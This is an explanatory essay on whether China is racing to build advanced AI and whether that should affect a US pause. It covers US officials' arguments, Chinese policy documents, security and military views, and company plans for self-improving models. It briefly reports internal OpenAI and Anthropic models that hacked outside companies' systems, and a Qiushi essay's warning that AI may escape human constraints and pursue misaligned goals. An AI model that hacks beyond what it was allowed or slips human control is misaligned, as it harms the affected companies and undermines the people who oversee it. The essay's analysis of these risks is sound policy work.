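# Is China racing to develop advanced AI, and should the answer affect whether the United States pauses?

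## What it means to race and what it means to pause

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. During 2026 the heads of several American AI companies began to argue that AI was developing faster than the means of keeping it safe, and some members of Congress proposed a temporary halt to development. The usual reply in Washington is to point to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark while arguing for talks with Beijing. Bessent added that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", not even the American defence budget, according to The Straits Times'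 *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

Other leading Republicans made the same case within about a week. On September 13, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In an interview the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" until May and still co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said it was "pretty clear they're not going to stop" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

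The idea that China is racing to develop advanced AI contains at least two claims, that China is trying to be first and that it could be first if the United States slowed. Either can be true without the other, since a country might try very hard but lack the chips, or have the means but use them for something else.

The officials also seem to object less to slowing down than to the government ordering it. In June, Sacks warned that overregulation could lose America its lead of only six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September, he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, since their two companies were the frontier; Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. Johnson also did not object to companies choosing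 to slow down. But a voluntary six-month delay would reduce the lead as much as a mandatory one. Sacks and Johnson's best reply is probably that a company can reverse its own decision overnight, while Congress takes much longer to repeal a statute.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Training and running such a model takes computing power (compute), mostly from specialised AI chips. The United States and its allies use export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

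AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as the AI policy publication Transformer points out in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A Chinese official who uses it may therefore mean little more than AI with many uses. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, however, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar count as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI.

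Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Much of the argument for racing depends on whether this happens. If each generation of AI speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it, and second place might be worth very little. Coming second in AI is roughly like coming second in any other technology if progress stays gradual.

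China's lag is the number of months since the best American models reached the level of the best Chinese models today. Fast following means gaining from a leader's progress in any way, including through published ideas and cheaper second-hand training data. One form of it is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Chinese companies release many of their models this way.

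### Five tests of whether a country is racing

A race, in the sense that matters for a pause, is a contest in which each side speeds up its work on advanced AI because it fears the other will get there first. Ordinary competition for customers or prestige is not enough. The Center for American Progress describes two simultaneous contests, one among companies within each country and one between the United States and China. Companies would still compete domestically without the international contest, so a Chinese company hurrying to beat a domestic rival is poor evidence that China is racing the United States.

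Five tests help to tell whether a country is in such a race.

1. Do its leaders say they want to get there first? Government plans, speeches and Party journals are the evidence for the state, and founders' interviews for the companies. This evidence is cheap to collect and easy to misread, because of the translation problem above and because governments announce plenty of aims that they never fund.
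2. How much effort does it commit? Budgets, company spending, chip purchases and data centres bear on this. So does the way a government shares out its chips: Transformer treats centralised compute as a necessary condition for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.
3. How fast is it moving? Model tests and the lag are the main measures here. Speed is weak evidence of intent, though, since a shortage of chips can hold back a country that is trying hard, and fast following can carry along one that has no plan to lead.
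4. Will it give up safety for speed? The evidence is in regulation, in testing before release, and in what officials do when a rule costs their companies time.
5. Does it speed up because its rival does? Here the timing counts: whether budgets, rules or release dates shift soon after an American advance, and whether officials give that advance as their reason. This test is closest to the definition and the hardest to run. A jump in Chinese spending after an American breakthrough might come from fear, or from businesses that have just noticed a market.

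The United States is a useful trial case because its officials have been so open. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by stating that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, which meets the first test. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks defended Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, arguing that the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. This counts towards the fourth and fifth tests because an official cited the rival as the reason for giving up a safety measure. Transformer reports both episodes.

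The fifth test also bears on what an American slowdown would do. If Chinese developers hurry because American ones do, a slowdown might lead them to ease off somewhat too. But if they would go at the same speed regardless, it would shrink the American lead without slowing them.

### Pause, pacing and release delay

"Slowdown" is an umbrella word for three different things, and the differences matter a good deal for China's chances.

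A pause is a halt to training models more capable than today's. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when more than 1,000 industry figures and scientists, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". If the labs refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. No such pause followed, but individual companies have since halted training briefly. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside companies' systems; both companies stopped training their new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

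The most far-reaching pause now before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The ban would be permanent, while a separate pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress,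 as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow without halting development. The word spread through "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers asked the US government only to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also granted part of the officials' premise, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not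 to slow alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, complained that the letter still understated the problem.

Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown, though he insisted that pacing does not mean an end to model training (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). When Senator Sanders introduced the bill, he said that slowing down was not enough: "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes" (press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

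A release delay holds a finished model back from the public while development continues. The Trump administration has already imposed some. According to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while Chinese open-weight models stayed exempt. The government thus slowed only American companies' releases, despite its position that it could not slow down because of China. The delays probably did little to reduce the American lead, because the companies could keep improving their models and Chinese developers could not distil models they had no way to query.

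### Alone, together or with everyone

Each kind of slowdown can be unilateral (by the United States alone), bilateral (by the United States and China together) or multilateral (by many countries). American release delays have been unilateral. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to explore bilateral pacing, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, thinks those two countries would be enough to begin with. PauseAI, an activist group, asks for a multilateral pause under a treaty.

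People who argue about a pause often answer one proposal with an objection to another. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, satirizes this habit in a dialogue. A supporter proposes an agreement with China that each side could verify and enforce, and the opponent replies that a unilateral pause would hand China the future. The supporter asks whether the worry is that China might refuse to sign, that it might cheat, or that the world might lose the benefits of AI, and gets the same reply each time. The supporter objects that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes PauseAI's condition that a treaty "also needs to be signed by China". The supporter also cites the researcher David Krueger, who describes a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then everyone else.

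The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes how Trump responded in September to Amodei, who had asked for safety standards shared among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Trump answered that America must not lose its lead. When CNN's Jake Tapper pressed Speaker Johnson that month about the executives' call for a global slowdown, Johnson argued against a moratorium by Congress.

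The blog is too favorable to its own side on one point. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would bind American developers immediately, while diplomats sought agreements abroad, and neither of the sponsors' announcements makes it wait for China. Bessent's objection is fair when applied to that part of the bill, and it needs an answer.

The officials need a different argument against a bilateral deal, and Sacks supplied one in the September post when he wrote that China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". Evidence about China's ambitions or its chips can only partly settle that diplomatic forecast. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November Bessent was preparing a US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", with a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing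 models before release. This means that Beijing will discuss the subject, though it doesn't amount to a pause or to pacing.

### How Washington came to believe in a race

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and urged more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years several senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. So when the 2023 letter called for a pause, the US government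 was already trying to slow China down and did not want to slow American development.

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, and it made the contest look much closer than many Americans had assumed. The new administration still treated AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The hacking incidents, the employees' letter and Amodei's call to slow down followed in the summer of 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call.

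Many of the people who spread the claim that China is racing stood to gain from it. In 2017, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation before the Senate. Palantir and Scale AI warned of China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a state bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would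 help China.

Transformer is not neutral. Its article draws on a paper by critics of the race story, one of them its own editor, and it discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. The companies involved also have different interests. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. But the lobbying record does make repetition of the race claim weaker evidence that it is true, because so many people had a financial stake in the claim that it would have become common knowledge in Washington whether or not anyone had checked it against Chinese sources.

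## What Chinese plans and leaders say about advanced AI

Most of the Chinese sources are public. Since 2017, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Politburo (the Communist Party's top leadership) have issued a series of statements about AI, and people on both sides of the argument quote the same few. The exact wording matters because it guides ministries and provinces, and local officials often compete to deliver whatever the leadership seems to want.

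### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 Five-Year Plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set a goal of world leadership by 2030 and listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Funding for the plan was modest. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic points out that the government's much-advertised "AI megaproject" spent only about $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

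At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi Jinping told scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI and called the technology a way for China to "seize the initiative in global scientific and technological competition". He did not use the term AGI. The Politburo first used it in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it called for the "development of artificial general intelligence" and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it.

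Xi returned to AI at another Politburo session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. The Jamestown Foundation translates his best-known phrase as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese (占领先机、赢得优势) is a little milder, since 先机 means the benefit of moving early and doesn't include "decisive", but it still expresses a wish to be ahead. Xi also called for progress in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China controls itself.

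In August 2025 the State Council issued "opinions" (formal guidance to ministries and provinces) on "AI+", an initiative to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public administration. The State Council wants adoption of what it calls new-generation intelligent terminals and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to be an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". None of these targets concerns how capable the best Chinese model should be.

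The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the previous plan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says this was the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document since the Politburo used the term in 2023. The newsletter considers the phrasing deliberately cautious, because it sets no date and specifies no method. Premier Li Qiang left AGI out of the annual Government Work Report he delivered that month. The writer Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, infers that AGI was important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year one. In the week of Li's report, the head of the state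 planning agency said that AI-related industries should reach more than 10 trillion yuan in annual sales by 2030.

### What 通用人工智能 means

The Five-Year Plan may not refer to AGI at all, because 通用人工智能 can also mean "general-purpose AI". Costigan prefers that translation. She reads the Chinese term as describing what people can do with the tool, whereas American definitions of AGI compare its intelligence with a human's.

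Some evidence from the bureaucracy supports her. A couple of months after the Politburo's 2023 statement, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily cited the meeting and explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. According to ChinaTalk, such articles often follow a big announcement to clarify it, which makes this one better evidence than an ordinary opinion piece. The industry ministry then made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described included data centres with 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

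Some evidence also supports the stronger meaning. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with 通用人工智能 in its name. They asked it to build agents with "human core cognitive abilities", which goes well beyond a chatbot with many uses. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is an older term for roughly what people now call AGI.

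The term 通用人工智能 probably covers everything from a versatile language model to human-level AI, and officials have had little reason to specify which they mean. They have a separate term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能. A January 2026 dialogue between the People's Daily commentator Peng Fei and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), contrasted superintelligence with the AGI that people discuss enthusiastically. So an official who wanted China to build superintelligence could say so plainly, and "exploring pathways" to 通用人工智能 falls well short of saying that.

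### Two readings of the same documents

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China in 2025 against the view that China is racing to develop advanced AI. They write that most of the government's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step towards it that will probably fall short. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also find it unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI, since the leaders had not made it a national priority or target. The leaders do want an economy that depends less on cheap exports, and they expect AI in factories and offices to help.

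Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke base much of their argument on timing. In their account, the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched the Western frontier during 2024. A government determined to build AGI might have responded with a crash programme, but the Chinese government pushed AI+ harder instead, and they saw no sign of an AI Manhattan Project. They add that a 2024 Party resolution promised private companies more freedom and proposed a system of AI security oversight, neither of which fits a state-run crash programme very well. They conclude that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the excuse.

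The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in its journal China Brief that AGI has become central to Chinese strategy and that China doesn't have to choose between pursuing AGI and adopting AI widely. It says that adoption brings in revenue and keeps the Party popular, that frontier research gives China powerful general models no foreign government can take away, and that each helps the other. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into products on a huge scale. Chinese officials call this arrangement the "new national system".

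Much of Jamestown's evidence comes from below the national level. The Beijing institute opened in 2020, and in 2023 the city government published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared computing power and funds for research on large models. The same winter, Inner Mongolia held an AGI competition for more than 120 companies and Anhui hosted one with more than 300 teams. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Jamestown sees a steady progression from these pilots to the State Council's opinions that August, which it thinks made AGI part of national planning.

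The national documents support this less well than Jamestown suggests. It says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" although he never used the term, and by that standard almost any call for basic research would count. It quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan, but a few paragraphs later says that policy in those years stopped short of using it. It also links the AI+ targets to AGI, but the targets measure adoption. If AI Safety in China is right that no major national document used the term between 2023 and March 2026, the AI+ opinions did not use it either. Because Jamestown counts adoption as part of the pursuit of AGI, it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI policy that would count against its view. It also leaves out the Politburo's 2023 statement, which is probably the best single passage for its side.

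The Five-Year Plan, which came out later, does support Jamestown's account. Its phrase "exploring pathways towards AGI" is close to one that Beijing's city government used three years earlier, in 2023. We would expect a local slogan to spread to a national plan like this if Jamestown's account were right.

The same line also weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that AGI was not a national target, though an aim with no date, budget or measure of success is a weak target. Otherwise the plan fits their reading well. According to AI Safety in China, the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is mostly about putting it to productive use. If China's leaders were becoming convinced that there was a race to AGI, they would presumably have shifted the plan toward frontier research instead.

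The plan's proposals on computing power are harder to interpret. They include exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would suit a serious attempt at AGI. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the planned national computing network as a way to use data centres more efficiently by sending work to half-idle ones. That would spread computing jobs across the country, whereas training a frontier model usually means concentrating chips.

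Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that China is "not racing to AGI" is less well supported if readers take it to mean that China is not trying to beat the United States. Chorzempa found military metaphors in the Five-Year Plan and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He thought this language was strikingly similar to that of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Chinese leaders plainly want to be ahead in AI as an industry and as a source of national power. There is much less evidence that they see AGI as the end point of this competition, or that they expect whoever builds it first to keep a permanent advantage. ChinaTalk also judged that the Skeptic had won its debate, because nothing clearly showed that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, though it warned that this was a snapshot from early 2025.

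The documents do show China reacting to the United States, mostly over chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the DigiChina forum that the new plan has a sharper, more security-driven technology agenda than the last one, which predates Washington's broad chip controls. The leadership responded to those controls with a national programme of self-reliance, a much larger response than the phrase that ChatGPT, judging by the timing, prompted in the Politburo's 2023 statement.

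### How leaders spoke of danger and rivalry in 2026

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He said AI held both huge opportunities and challenges for governance, and made four proposals, including one to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. He has also spoken of managing AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Intrinsic risks come from the technology itself, and derivative risks come from how people use it. The foreign ministry's spokesperson used nearly the same terms in September, as Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reported, so this seems to be agreed wording. The industry minister had said in March that AI must "remain under the control of people".

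"Control" of AI can mean people's control over the machine or the Party's control over what people do with it. Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, wrote mostly about the Party's control in an essay published on September 13 in the magazine China Cyberspace. *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service 經濟通 (ET Net), lists the six risks he described. Political security comes first, because hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours. Next are cyberattacks, leaks of data through foreign AI products, technological monopoly, disruption of social order, and changes in warfare. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

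Chen writes about rivalry throughout the essay. He calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and says China must "seize the initiative" as well as guard against the dangers. He cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks are becoming automated. He complains, in discussing monopoly, that some countries use national security as a pretext to restrict technology, which describes American export controls. He proposes tighter monitoring and closer Party leadership, along with more research on AI's basic principles, chips and software, according to Lianhe Zaobao's (联合早报) *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing sees AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and not as a shared humanitarian mission, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de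 los peligros* (2026).

Chen's essay comes closer than any of the plans to the definition of racing, because it both cites American advances as a danger and asks for faster Chinese work. But he wants China to catch up in chips and defend itself against hacking. As a security chief, he also has an obvious interest in describing AI as a threat that calls for more security.

Two months later, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a very different warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay with the byline Qing Yuan (青原). It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Worried American researchers make a similar argument. The warning takes up one sentence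 of a long essay, between a passage on autonomous weapons and another on the gap between rich and poor countries.

Readers disagree about how far this sentence speaks for the leadership. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects the reactions on the forum LessWrong. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence rather than the runaway self-improvement that "intelligence explosion" suggests in English. This last doubt is less important because the sentence also refers unambiguously to misaligned goals and human survival.

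It is harder to tell how much authority the warning about survival carries. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech twice but does not attribute the warning to him. On November 27, Qiushi's website (求是网) published a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which repeated the sentence word for word. The repetition makes an editorial slip very unlikely, but it is not independent evidence of what the Politburo thinks. Senior Party editors now seem to consider extinction risk a respectable subject, which is new and important, but the evidence does not show that the leadership has accepted the argument.

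Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down either. The essay recommends laws, monitoring, emergency plans, keeping AI under human control and giving industry room to experiment. It attacks unilateral export controls and suggests that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Gao Wen, who now sits on a national advisory committee on AI, still said in December that development comes first, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026).

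### Military AI

China could compete hard in military AI without trying to be the first to reach AGI. Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentised" (智能化), with AI helping to find targets, control drones and advise commanders. Chen ends his essay's list of risks with this subject, writing that whoever has the algorithms for sharper perception, better judgment and more precise strikes will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which he says AI went from a supporting role to a key one.

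*The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, by Alex Colville of the China Media Project, summarises a journal article by researchers at the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The researchers want AI to run unmanned systems such as drones and robot dogs, spot weaknesses in security systems, speed up decisions, improve supply and make battle simulations more realistic. They also foresee resistance from a traditional military and a "trust crisis", because officers cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions. Colville warns that an article the army lets foreigners read may be signalling or misdirection, but notes that the Wall Street Journal found a similar interest in drones with the help of other sources.

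Almost nothing on that list requires a frontier model, let alone AGI. A drone that recognises a tank, for example, needs a small, reliable model that fits on the drone. An American pause on training more capable models would therefore do little to slow this kind of competition on either side, and Chinese spending on it is weak evidence about whether China is racing to AGI. Cyberwarfare is the main exception. The American models that Chen named are dangerous because of their general capability, so a military that wanted to match them would have a reason to want its own frontier models. If the Chinese government does come to believe in a race for the most advanced AI, hacking seems the most likely reason.

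### How far to trust official texts

Chinese official writing is full of stock phrases that foreign readers easily mistake for news. In *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), the newsletter Sinification, which follows debates within the Chinese establishment, dismissed much of July's Chinese commentary on AI as "boilerplate". A slogan about seizing the initiative signals to officials that AI is important but doesn't commit them to building anything in particular. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese documents at Georgetown University, calls the Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American readers mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

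Local AGI programmes are even harder to interpret, because officials have reasons to announce them whether or not they believe in AGI. Schaefer describes how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could supply them. The competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui may have come from the same habit of attaching the leadership's latest phrase to a project that would bring in companies and money.

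The Beijing institute is a more serious effort, but even it may use "AGI" to mean something different from what San Francisco's AI companies mean. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, argued in July that China's deeper weakness is its dependence on concepts and paradigms that Americans have defined, so he doesn't seem to be trying to beat OpenAI by using its methods.

Official reassurances deserve the same scepticism. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate takes this as evidence against a race, while the Believer thinks a diplomat would say it whether or not China was racing. Chinese state media also report AI's dangers selectively. In January 2026, Colville reports, three state outlets covered research showing that a small amount of bad training data can make a model misbehave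 across many subjects. They implied that the researchers had found this only in Western models, although the researchers had also tested one from Alibaba.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. If Xi had ordered a crash programme for AGI, a Five-Year Plan probably wouldn't mention it, so the absence of one from public documents is only moderate evidence that none exists. Such a programme would still need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, most of whom now work for companies.

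## What Chinese companies aim for, spend and release

Chinese companies state their ambitions much more plainly than the Party does. During 2026 the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu each named AGI, superintelligence or self-improving AI as a goal, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said he wanted to build an organisation devoted to AGI. Yet these companies spend far less than their American competitors and give away many of their best models. A company can pursue AGI without racing anyone, so the reasons their leaders give for hurrying matter as much as the goal.

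### What the founders say they want

Liang Wenfeng, who built DeepSeek with the profits of his hedge fund, spoke to investors for four hours in May 2026, when the company was raising outside money for the first time. A transcript leaked in July. The Low Down translates parts of it in *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* and warns that Liang has not confirmed it. The gist is probably right, because it matches a May report by Bloomberg, cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding*, that he was putting AGI ahead of short-term profit.

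In the transcript, Liang describes something close to recursive self-improvement. He says "the next model we train should help our own development", so that DeepSeek can build the one after it faster, and he calls this the fastest route to AGI. AI already helps his researchers but cannot yet do their work alone. He thinks the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, and says nobody has made it work. He expects AGI to arrive gradually, though progress may speed up as AI does more of the research.

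ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses the leaked minutes, argues that Liang doesn't sound as if he is racing against time. DeepSeek's researchers apparently seldom work overtime and spend about half their hours on projects they choose themselves. Liang seems to expect America to stay ahead in capability for now, while China drives down the price of AI as it did with many manufactured goods. He sounds most nationalistic about chips, using the phrase "historic mission" when he talks about ending China's dependence on foreign hardware.

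Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference on September 22, 2026, that its Qwen team will train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (a rough measure of size) as it pursues superintelligence, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). The current flagship Qwen model has 2.4 trillion. Wu also wants Alibaba's data centres to exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

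The same day, Alibaba (2026) described an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max worked on improving itself. In about a month of automated runs, the model completed 33 cycles of designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors. The resulting version scored 45 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 40. The model was doing research work, but improving an existing model is easier than designing its successor.

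In September, Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, announced in a stock exchange filing that it would raise about HK$39.3 billion (US$5 billion), partly to develop self-improving AI. The filing defines a "fully self-training" system in which each GLM model trains in an environment that the previous one built. The older model would also generate and check training data, turn real tasks into practice problems and improve the software that runs the models. About 60% of the money is for this system, the next model and the computing power for both, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu reveals GLM-6.0 early"). The filing gives no separate budget for the self-training system, so its share could be small.

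A few days later Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, made the more modest claim that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed, as 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reported. In two weeks GLM-5.3-Flash had roughly tripled the throughput of the system that serves it to users. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every risky change. Tang said the AI agents seldom got stuck writing code. More often they couldn't tell why something had got worse, so his engineers gave them quick checks that traced a fault to a particular piece of software. These changes made the model cheaper to run, which frees chips for research but doesn't itself make the model more capable.

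Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, joined from OpenAI in 2025. In a June 2026 talk, he said his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. He also suggested that China's advantage may lie in smaller, efficient models for everyday tasks, and said he had chosen Tencent largely because it had so many products and good problems to work on (transcribed in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*). In January, he told a Beijing panel that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. He gave continual learning, which Liang also sees as missing, as an example of a problem they don't know how to approach (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*).

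All four stood to gain from their statements. Liang and Zhipu wanted investors' money, Alibaba's shares rose 5% on the day of Wu's speech, and Yao has to recruit researchers who could earn much more in California. But Liang put his own money into DeepSeek, providing 40% of its 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) funding round. Zhipu's filing is also better evidence than a speech, because a listed company has to account for how it uses the money it raises.

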